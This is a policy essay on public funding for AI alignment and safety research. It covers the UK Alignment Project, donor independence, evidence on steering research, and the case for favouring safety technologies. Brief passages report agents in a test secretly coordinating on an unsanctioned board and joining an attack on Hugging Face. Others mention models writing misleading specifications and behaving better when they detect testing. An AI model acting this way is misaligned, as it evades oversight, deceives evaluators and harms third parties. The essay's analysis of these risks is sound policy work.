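AISI funds a wider range of research. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, meaning making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced more than £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million each. Amazon's cloud computing business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors offered to back start-ups. The other supporters included Anthropic, two Canadian research bodies, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and ARIA.

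Researchers had six weeks to apply. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and checked them for relevance, feasibility, originality and the strength of the team. It invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 60 won grants, about one in thirteen of the original applicants. The number of applications shows that many researchers would like to work on alignment if someone paid them. It is harder to know how many had good ideas, since a first application took fairly little work and AISI may have chosen the length of the shortlist to fit its budget.

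The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. Alignment overlaps with older problems in these fields. Economists, for instance, have long studied how a client can reward an expert whose work the client cannot judge, which is much like supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. The breadth may also bring in people who would never have applied to a computer science programme. The drawback, as with the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, is that 60 projects on different subjects have no common task on which they can be compared.

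The fund had grown to over £27 million when AISI awarded the grants in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* credited £5.6 million of this to OpenAI, with additional money from Microsoft and others. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of its growth since the launch. The average grant was roughly £450,000.

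The government also promised a second round that summer, but it did not open as planned. By August 2026, AISI's website *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. A gap between rounds matters more in a new field, because a researcher who has just moved into alignment may have no other funder. In October the Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is more than four times the Alignment Project's fund, but the announcement describes the money as paying for testing, research and technical standards.

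AISI also gives smaller grants through its Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad for work on the institute's priorities. AISI asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without the grant. This is the right criterion for a public funder, but applicants have an incentive to claim they meet it.

### Company money and independence

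OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all sell AI models or access to them, and all support the Alignment Project. AISI tests models from leading companies and advertises its "priority access to top models" when it recruits staff. AISI therefore depends on some of the same companies for the models it tests and for part of the money it gives out.

When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, its research vice-president, Mia Glaese, argued that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams needed to test different assumptions. This is a good reason to pay outsiders through a government body instead of hiring them. OpenAI also said that its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. AISI runs the selection, and more than a dozen organisations share the funding. There is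 also a fairness argument that companies that create a risk should help pay to reduce it.

The project is not completely separate from its donors. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on its advisory board, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A donor is unlikely to interfere with a particular grant, which would look very bad, and is more likely to have influence because it could refuse to give again. Officials who want another £5.6 million may avoid subjects that would embarrass a donor, even if nobody asks them to. Alignment research also suits companies because better-behaved models are easier to sell. The government made this argument at the launch, when it called trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. Companies would benefit less from research on whether they should delay a model, or on how regulators could catch a company that hides a problem.

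Credits create a different sort of dependence, because researchers who run experiments on one company's free computing or models will tend to ask questions that those products can answer. This could matter much more for Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab than for the Alignment Project. The Treasury is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in model credits. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but the lab would still find it hard to do without them.

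ARIA has had its own conflict of interest. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, joined Anthropic around the beginning of September 2026 to run the company's international affairs. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he resigned from ARIA on 7 September, after Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons select committee, raised concerns. Clifford said he wanted to avoid distracting from ARIA's work, while The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* cites a Guardian report that senior MPs had forced him out. ARIA's programme directors choose its projects, so a chair has little say over individual grants. But ARIA had just rebuilt a programme around the expectation that companies like Anthropic would supply the AI, and even an innocent overlap would have made that decision harder to defend.

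The Alignment Project is probably better with the companies' money than without it. The extra money paid for a lot more research, and the project's public and charitable backers could keep it going on a smaller scale if a company left. It would be easier to trust if the companies committed money several years in advance, so that none of them could withhold the next payment over one awkward result.

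### Results so far

Neither programme has yet produced much that outsiders can judge. Safeguarded AI has funded a large body of theory, and several of those projects have already closed. Under ARIA's 2025 timetable, the theorists were to deliver a full definition of their modelling and proof languages in September 2026, with the software to follow about a year later. The cybersecurity projects were also due to start in September 2026, so a team that started on time would have finished only one eight-week cycle by early December.

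The most useful evidence will come from the red team's reports. If the attackers keep breaking verified components by going around the proofs, specifications are now the main difficulty, and making proofs easier to produce will not help much. If the components hold up, the next question is whether anyone will install them. Adoption was slow after HACMS, and ARIA has only until the end of 2027 to find users and maintainers for the tools, both of which Ammann lists as open problems. She also asks whether AI models will stay easy enough to direct through 2030, since an AI system that deliberately wrote misleading specifications would defeat the scheme where it relies on human judgement.

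The Alignment Project's grants are less than a year old. Papers will appear before anyone can tell whether the research changed how companies train their models. AISI could find out sooner whether the fund brought new people into the field by checking how many grant recipients had worked on alignment before and how many are still working on it when their grants end.

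## How far public money can redirect research

Judging how much a funder changed an AI capability means guessing what would have happened without the money. Economists have been able to measure the effect of funding in medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, uses rules that leave partly to luck which grant applications it funds.

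### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Most NIH grants go to scientists who propose their own projects. The agency also issues targeted calls, each reserving roughly $2-3 million for a narrow topic such as treatments for opioid abuse. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics.

He first had to measure how far each call was from each scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that compares the topics in two texts:

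similarity = sum, over all topics, of (topic's weight in text 1 × topic's weight in text 2)

A topic's weight in a text rises with how much the text uses it and falls with the square root of how common the topic is overall. Comparing two texts multiplies their weights for each shared topic, so a topic that is a hundred times rarer counts a hundred times more. Two papers about the Zika virus therefore score as much more similar than two papers that both mention infection.

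Myers then looked at who applied for which calls, how much each call offered, and how many competitors a scientist could expect. Scientists mostly applied for calls close to their existing work. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the effect of being in the top 1 per cent for similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted applicants, but much less strongly.

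NIH would have to offer about four times as much money to get a scientist to move one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference between projects) further from their earlier work. Myers illustrates this distance with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project. Testing a vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV, also in monkeys, would be about one standard deviation further away, though most outsiders would hardly call that a change of direction.

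Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, put the cost of a 30 per cent change in a scientist's research direction at roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant. The abstract of his 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put it at an extra $1 million a year. The two figures agree if a grant lasts four years. At that rate, shifting 100 scientists by the same amount would cost $100 million a year.

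Myers also checked whether the winners did the research the NIH had asked for. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Dinerstein (2019) reports in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* that, according to the working paper, winners published 16 to 24 per cent more, in journals of about the same standing.

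The estimate is probably somewhat high for popular subjects. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and scientists may have been avoiding those topics for good reasons. Myers also concluded that the extra cost of steering may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for targeted grants.

### From public grants to private patents

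Companies turn research into products, so a funder also needs to know whether its grants change what companies do. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traces NIH grants to the papers they supported and then to the company patents citing them, from 1980 to 2012.

Comparing well-funded and poorly funded subjects would mislead, because governments and companies both put money into promising ones. The study avoids this problem by using the NIH's funding rule. Committees rank applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order until its money runs out. An application just above the cut-off is hardly better than one just below it. Suppose two research areas each have ten applications close to the cut-off. Each would get about five grants on average, but one gets seven and the other three. The difference is mostly luck, and the researchers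 used such differences to estimate the effect of extra money.

Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two to three grants. They also counted patents in related areas that did not build directly on NIH work, so the figure accounts for private research that public money may have replaced. But half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

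The study is good evidence that public research speeds up private invention, but weaker evidence that a funder can direct it. The windfalls also went to projects that scientists had mostly chosen themselves, so they show the effect of more money rather than the effect of officials picking a new direction.

### What may not carry over to AI

Changing topic is probably cheaper in AI than in biomedicine. According to Myers, single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000 and may be useless for studying another disease. An AI researcher can usually run a new kind of experiment on the same computers. AI researchers may also lose more by staying with the same topic. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that machine learning researchers who stuck to their earlier topics after 2013 published more but had less influence. This is an association, so it doesn't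 prove that switching would have helped any particular person. Still, a funder pushing in the direction the field is already going should need much less than Myers's fourfold increase. Pushing against the field could take more money, since researchers can leave for a company.

A count of AI patents would miss much of what public research contributed to the field, because AI companies can keep a method secret, sell access to a model or give the software away. Drug companies, by contrast, depend on patents to earn back their research costs.

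In 2008 the NIH paid for 28 per cent of American medical research, and drug, biotechnology and medical device companies paid for 59 per cent. Public money pays for a far smaller share of AI research.

Losing funding can also push researchers to change topics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues had trouble getting funding as relations between the two countries worsened, and tended to change topics. Those who stayed closest to their old subjects lost more funding. Nobody designed this pressure as a research policy, and it probably pushed some scientists into work they were less good at.

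### Military calls and the relabelling reply

A grant can also influence how researchers think about their work. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman studied US Defense Department calls for proposals from 2007 to 2023. Of the 46,175 calls they took from a government database, 9,292 came from the department, and they kept 7,187 documents. They used software to search the documents, find calls that the department reissued every year, and sort passages by theme. Then they closely read a selection, including three long-running series of basic research calls and DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

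The US Department of Defense defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind, yet many of its calls for basic research proposals mention war. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the department sought "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. In a call for historically Black colleges, the Army suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery.

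Widder and colleagues also found a pattern they call "one small problem". In a call for research, the funder praises a method, names one limitation, and asks for work to overcome it in military conditions. In a 2021 call, for example, the funder praised the success of reinforcement learning at chess and Go but doubted that it works on practical problems.

Widder and colleagues argue that military calls for grant proposals "enlist" researchers. An applicant learns to describe problems as the military would, while calling the research "basic" makes it easier not to think about weapons. Researchers also enlist the military, because their promises shape what it asks for. Widder and colleagues are critics of military research, and they chose documents to interpret, so their study does not measure how common each pattern is. Their evidence about the calls is convincing, but they did not track what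 the grant winners did.

A long-standing objection is that researchers relabel work they would do anyway, and the department's funding calls partly support it. Widder and colleagues found that particular techniques appeared in the calls shortly after becoming fashionable in universities. Between two versions of a 2013 social science call, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of a popular algorithm. If the department follows the field, a researcher can fit existing work to a call by adding a paragraph about its military use.

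Health research offers a partial test of how far funders can redirect research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the resulting papers. The funders' priorities clearly changed the projects, but changed the papers only moderately. Some of that gap is probably due to relabelling, and some may be due to the difficulty of doing what the proposal promised. The winners Myers studied did change what they published, so relabelling cannot explain everything. Applying his comparison of winners and similar losers to military AI grants would be a good way to find out how much relabelling there is.

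### Public and private money now

The NSF spends about $700 million a year on AI, according to *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) from the AAU, an association of leading American research universities. That includes 29 National AI Research Institutes, each based at a university with outside partners. In July 2025 the NSF announced $100 million, with the bank Capital One and the chip maker Intel, for five institutes and a central hub. Their subjects include mental health, new materials and drug development, so much of the money funds the use of AI in other fields.

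The NSF provides roughly a quarter of federal support for AI research at American universities, according to its fact sheet *AI Impacts*. If all of the NSF's $700 million in annual AI funding went to universities, total federal support for that research would be about $2.8 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the NSF's money goes elsewhere.

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $655 million for AI in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). It also proposed cutting the agency's ordinary budget to just under $4 billion, $4.8 billion less than Congress had approved for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That would cut the budget by more than half, and about a sixth of what remained would go to AI. Only Congress can make the cut, but under the request AI would displace other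 sciences, including some that AI researchers draw on.

Figures for other governments are older and measure different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, counts public contracts only up to 2024 and includes grants only for the United States. For China, it gives an estimate of state-backed investment in AI companies rather than research spending.

| Money | Period | Amount |
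|---|---|---|
| US public contracts and grants for AI | 2013-2024 | $20.4 billion |
| European public contracts for AI, including Britain | 2013-2024 | $3.7 billion |
| British part of the European total | 2024 alone | $454 million |
| Chinese government guidance funds invested in AI firms | 2000-2023 | $184 billion |
| NSF spending on AI | one year | $0.7 billion |
| Private investment in AI, United States | 2025 | $285.9 billion |
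| Google's capital spending | 2025 | over $150 billion |

Europe's total without Britain is about $2.1 billion over twelve years. Britain has since promised more money for AISI. China's private investment in 2025 was only $12.4 billion, according to Quartz, but its state funds make it a poor example of a country where companies outspend the government.

Google's capital spending in 2025 was more than 200 times what the NSF spends on AI in a year. Much of that spending went on things other than research, and American private investment includes money for selling products. Even so, companies produced over 90 per cent of the "notable" AI models of 2025, according to UNU, the United Nations University. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for advancing the state of the art, being widely cited or having historical importance, so the share describes only the most prominent work.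 This fits Koch and Peterson's argument that companies have replaced government as the main influence on the field.

The Alignment Project's £27 million shows how small a public programme can be beside one company. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the calculation is:

- £27 million × 1.30 = $35.1 million
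- $17 billion ÷ 92 days ÷ 24 hours = $7.7 million an hour
- $35.1 million ÷ $7.7 million = about 4.6 hours

Anthropic therefore took in as much as the whole fund in four to five hours, at any exchange rate between $1.20 and $1.40. Revenue has to cover expenses, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. But if it had spent 1 per cent of the quarter's revenue on alignment research, that would have been $170 million, almost five times the fund.

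### What public funders can still do

Governments that can't outbid companies can make a neglected topic easier to work on. Myers's results suggest this is a better use of a small budget than paying established scientists to switch topics. He noted that almost no funder pays for the switch itself, such as the months a laboratory needs to learn a new subject. In AI, a ready-made data set saves every laboratory much of that work, as DARPA's speech recordings did. The NSF's 2027 budget request includes very large data sets for AI across the sciences, which other researchers could reuse.

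Shared tests still cost little for their influence, as they did for DARPA. The administration wants to raise the budget of CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, to $27 million. That is tiny by the industry's standards, but a test mostly needs independence and good design. Companies can ignore a test, however, unless customers or regulators care about the scores.

Access to computing is the hardest of these to provide. The NSF is paying $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, for an open AI project for science led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. No public funder will match the biggest companies' data centres. Researchers can still do a lot with less computing, particularly when they study models that others have trained, but they then depend on whoever supplies the models and chips.

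Training doctoral students may have the longest-lasting effect. Myers found that the NIH's influence on established scientists faded once their grants ended, but a doctoral student has no old topic to go back to. He didn't study students, so this is only a likely extension of his result. Many students will join companies, which is a loss to universities but is also how DARPA's speech and driving researchers came to influence commercial products.

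Public money should make the most difference to work that no company will pay for, such as translation for languages with few customers or security proofs for free software. But what companies will pay for keeps changing, as ARIA found with its cancelled machine learning award, so a funder has to reassess it far more often than the usual three-to-five-year grant allows.

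## Should public funders favour safety technologies?

Companies neglect some work that would reduce the risks of AI. Supporters of differential technology development want public funders to pay for that work first, so that protections are ready before the dangers arrive.

### The order of arrival

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that bans probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent governments. Imperfect rules may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but not for a weapon that copies itself, because a single breach could be fatal. Governments can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the dangers of others, such as vaccines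 that could protect people from biological weapons.

In 2022 a group that included his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg turned this into advice for research funders and regulators. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) wrote that the approach works only if someone can anticipate what a technology will do and someone can change when it arrives, which they thought were both sometimes possible. A journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the idea but kept both conditions.

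*Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a post announcing the paper, defined three classes of technology that reduce risk. The everyday examples in this table come from Sandberg's later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. The AI examples are only suggestions.

| Class | How it reduces risk | Everyday example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Capturing carbon at a power station | Training a model to refuse to help with attacks |
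| Defensive | Limits the harm without changing the risky technology | Seat belts | Programs that repair software flaws before attackers find them |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power | A narrow system that does one job, in place of a general-purpose agent |

Solar power shows how early funding can help a substitute arrive sooner. According to Sandberg, the price of a panel falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles. Suppose manufacturers have sold 1,000 panels at $100 each, and most buyers will switch from coal only when a panel costs $33. The price falls to $80 after one doubling, then to $64, $51 and $41, and reaches $33 after 32,000 sales. If few people buy at $100, the price stays high. A government that pays the difference between the market price and $33 on the next 31,000 panels will spend less than $570,000, or about $18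 a panel. After that, any further fall in price comes from unsubsidised sales.

Timing matters even more for a defence. Sandberg's example is encryption that can resist a quantum computer, a new kind of machine that could eventually break nearly all current encryption. A spy can record messages now and decrypt them when such a machine exists. A hospital that has to keep its records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to replace its software therefore needs the new encryption 18 years before the quantum computer arrives.

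### Which AI work to hasten

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, identifies the ability to do AI research as the most worrying AI capability. An AI system that can improve AI could speed up progress so much that people have no time to respond. The note proposes that an international project control the largest training runs aimed at that ability, and that companies remain free to do most other work. By late 2026 AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so controlling those training runs would mean taking away something the companies use every day.

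The other half is easier to adopt. Governments would speed up the development of AI systems that help people cope with rapid change by forecasting, analysing policies, reasoning about ethical problems, finding agreements that benefit both sides, and teaching officials quickly. They could fund these systems with grants or prizes, build them directly, or make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy, at a set price, any product that passes a test. The writer admits that someone might retrain a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. Some of the helpful abilities are also risky in themselves, since a system that forecasts well enough to advise a finance minister could help a general plan a surprise attack.

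American proposals concentrate on making AI trustworthy. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, which studies innovation policy, gave Congress a list in 2023. Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, asked for four kinds of research:

- Work on how models reach their answers, perhaps on the scale of the Human Genome Project.
- Better defences against hackers, including ways to keep a model encrypted even while it is running, so that a thief would need physical access to the computer.
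- Better tests, with a public ranking like the one that NIST runs for face recognition.
- Ways to train models on sensitive data without exposing it.

He also suggested that the NSF pool money with companies and charities. OpenAI had launched a grant programme for defensive cybersecurity that year, but it had only $1 million.

In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists published a more detailed plan, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, in which Kraprayoon (2025) proposed a consortium led by DARPA and the NSF. Companies would contribute computing and access to their models. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies could use the results commercially. Kraprayoon also wanted a fellowship for young researchers, some of whom would hand out small, quick grants. It would cost about $40 million a year.

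He thought agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research money. For the NSF, which spends about $700 million a year on AI, that would be $35 million to $70 million. The fellowship alone would use more than half of the $70 million. The next month, the White House's Action Plan gave DARPA the lead in a similar effort, which became AI Forge.

Kraprayoon warned that AI agents might coordinate out of people's sight, and that existing research was not keeping up. Such coordination soon occurred. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

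### Why companies underpay for safety

The economic case for all these proposals is that safety knowledge is a public good. One company can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it once it is published. Suppose a new way to detect dangerous behaviour costs $10 million to develop and would save each of ten AI companies $3 million. Together they would save $30 million, but no company will spend $10 million to save $3 million, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that countries can free-ride on each other in the same way.

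*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research consists mostly of ideas and code, which spread to rivals more easily than machines do. Public grants are the standard remedy for such spillovers. The paper also considers requiring AI companies to buy insurance from a shared insurer, which could then pay for safety research for all of them.

Companies don't neglect every kind of safety, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because they compete for customers. The provider may invest too little, because its fees give it only part of the benefit. The main version of the model assumes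 that chatbot mistakes don't harm the provider's reputation, which is not very realistic. The model also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the jet airliner as its best example of a market supplying safety. The first commercial jet, the Comet, had three crashes in its first year, and its makers never really recovered. Rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen thinks markets supply safety much less well when harm is slow, is hard to measure, or falls on people who never bought the product. A company that sells an AI model has a good reason to stop it insulting customers, but much less reason to study whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

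### How much research is about safety

The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. A language model sorted every paper into one of four groups by its title and abstract. Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019 and 8.3 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences because the third had not yet taken place.

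Other counts are lower. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method on ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives only about 2 per cent for all AI research, even with a very broad definition of safety. But its data stop in 2023, just before the share at the big conferences jumped, and include many papers that would never appear at those conferences.

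Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, because companies publish only some of their research on capabilities, and safety researchers post much of their work outside conferences. A low share also doesn't prove neglect, because nobody has worked out the right share, and a funder mainly needs to know what the next grant would add. The breakdown by subject is more useful. Over the whole period, the three conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability (how models work inside), but only 55 on testing for dangerous capabilities and nine on control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is trying to cause harm.

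### Safety research can make AI more capable

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model, many times over. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the model is trained to produce answers that this program scores highly. Companies use the method to stop models from giving toxic or dangerous answers. It also makes models better at following instructions, which helped turn them into products that millions of people wanted to use.

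It is unclear how much safety work has sped up AI. Nielsen says only that some of it has "plausibly" done so. Blomquist and colleagues note that AI progress can also help safety, since some safety measures need advanced models to work.

Favouring safety technologies can help even if it also speeds up dangerous abilities, as long as it speeds up the protections more. If a project brings a dangerous ability forward by three months and the protection against it by twelve, people gain nine months of protection. Funders can also prefer subjects such as detecting stolen models, which do little for a model's general abilities. But researchers cannot always identify these subjects in advance, because a method that looks purely protective may turn out to help sell products.

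Past programmes do not settle whether funders can make AI safer without also making it more capable. The HACMS programme made a helicopter harder to hack without making it fly any better, which is encouraging, but the helicopter's software did not learn, so the result may not apply to AI models that do. ARIA's proof-checking tools could make AI models better at reasoning as well as safer.

### The technology may arrive anyway

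The history of public funding gives the most support to the objection that a funder achieves little by paying for something companies were about to build. ARIA cancelled the largest award in its Safeguarded AI programme for this reason, and companies would very likely have moved to neural translation without DARPA or the European Commission.

The objection applies even more strongly to attempts to slow a technology by refusing to fund it. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Sandberg recounts that privately funded work on embryonic stem cells continued, and that American states began funding it to keep researchers from moving abroad. In AI, companies outspend governments many times over, so a public funder that stopped supporting a commercially promising subject would hardly delay it.

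If every important technology will eventually arrive, though, funders can mainly influence the order. A year's head start for a defence can be valuable even if someone would have built it later. Companies may also supply only the profitable part. The AI Cyber Challenge got around this by requiring its finalists to release their systems openly. This reply works only if the funder can estimate, before it pays, how much time its money will gain.

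### Nobody knows which technologies will matter

Forecasters have often been wrong about whether a technology would be dangerous. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. According to Sandberg, American engineers translated it and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

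Experts also disagree about what counts as defensive. Nielsen's examples include a shield against nuclear missiles, which protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies worth hastening. Many people who now worry about AI would most want to slow superintelligence.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper problem, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* presents as a conflict between knowledge and control. People can still change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology has usually become hard to change.

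Having many independent funders makes both valuable and harmful projects more likely to be funded. If five funders each have a 30 per cent chance of recognising a valuable project, the chance that at least one will pay for it is 83 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one will do so is 41 per cent.

Sandberg replies that people often disagree about whether a technology is good, but less often about what would make it safer. Prediction is also easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with nuclear weapons, or when abilities grow gradually. Some defences are useful even if the forecast behind them is wrong. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now protecting the internet. The weaknesses did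 not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers had designed to resist quantum computers.

Past programmes support this objection where funders tried to pick a winning method. DARPA, for example, overrated expert systems and underrated speech recognition. The historical record gives less reason to doubt forecasts of problems. People knew decades ago that hackers would attack software, though they could not have predicted which tool would stop them.

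### Safety has no clear measure

DARPA's speech programme succeeded partly because everyone agreed on word error rate as the measure of progress. The Explainable AI programme had no comparable measure, and its results are still in dispute. Drawing on earlier work, Sandberg argues more generally that technology is best at solving social problems when people can judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria and when researchers are improving something that already exists.

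A bad measure of safety can be worse than none. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and that only 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race. Silva argues more broadly that the people who define safety also decide whose harm counts. However far one thinks AI safety should cover discrimination, a programme that rewards whatever a computer can score will produce more work that scores well, whether or not it protects anyone. Advanced models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested, a problem that speech researchers never had.

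This objection is only partly right, because the AI Cyber Challenge and HACMS had usable measures. Where a subject has no measure, funders can first pay to develop one, as Watney and Kraprayoon both propose. This will be slow, and a funder may have to accept several competing tests for some years before one proves reliable.

### Governments may use the money for other ends

Officials who can direct research towards safety can also direct it towards weapons or the government's political priorities. A safety programme that depends on one administration's support may also end when that administration leaves office. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2023 order by President Biden that made companies share safety information about powerful models with the government. President Trump rescinded the order.

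Past programmes support this objection. The Defense Department paid for most early American AI, and DARPA steered machine translation towards English for military reasons. The idea of favouring safety technologies leaves room for military uses. Bostrom wrote that technologies helping attackers and defenders equally are still worth having if "responsible" countries develop them, and most governments consider themselves responsible. Kraprayoon also presents safety research partly as a way to keep the United States ahead and get AI into the armed forces.

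Refusing to fund safety technologies would not stop governments from steering AI development, because they will go on paying for military AI either way. It would be better to divide the safety money among several bodies, at least some outside defence ministries, and to publish the results. Some protections are also worth sharing with a rival. Forethought's note suggests that AI systems which find mutually beneficial treaties would help the United States even if its adversaries had them too.

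### What a funder would do differently

A funder that took the policy seriously would start by looking for work that companies neglect. Before each award, it could pay independent forecasters to predict what companies will offer by the time the grant ends, rather than rely on applicants' claims, and later check how accurate the forecasts were. It could also look for subjects with few researchers. AI control, with nine papers at the big conferences, looks more promising than interpretability, though the funder would first have to count work published elsewhere.

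A public funder that favoured safety technologies would spend a larger share of its budget on tests and tools than most research councils do. A neutral body would hold back part of each test and replace it regularly, so that companies could not train their models on the answers. The tools would be free, and someone would have a long-term contract to maintain them, since a university team usually moves on when its grant ends.

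The funder would also decide in advance when to stop. For a programme on writing proofs, it might promise to end the grants once a commercially available model could prove 90 per cent of the theorems in the programme's test, and to move the money to the harder job of checking specifications. Good researchers would avoid the programme unless it offered teams some protection, perhaps six months' pay for staff and a guarantee that doctoral students could finish.

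Finally, the funder would pay people to use the results. From the 1960s, American nuclear weapons had electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, introduced them slowly, and may have set the codes to all zeros. AI companies could likewise resist a safety tool that slows their products down. The AI Cyber Challenge paid for adoption on a small scale by funding help for the maintainers of free software. An advance market commitment could do the same on a larger scale, but only for products that can be judged by a test, such as software that repairs security flaws. For interpretability, a funder could instead pay for researchers to spend a year inside an AI company, adapting their tools to the models its engineers are building.
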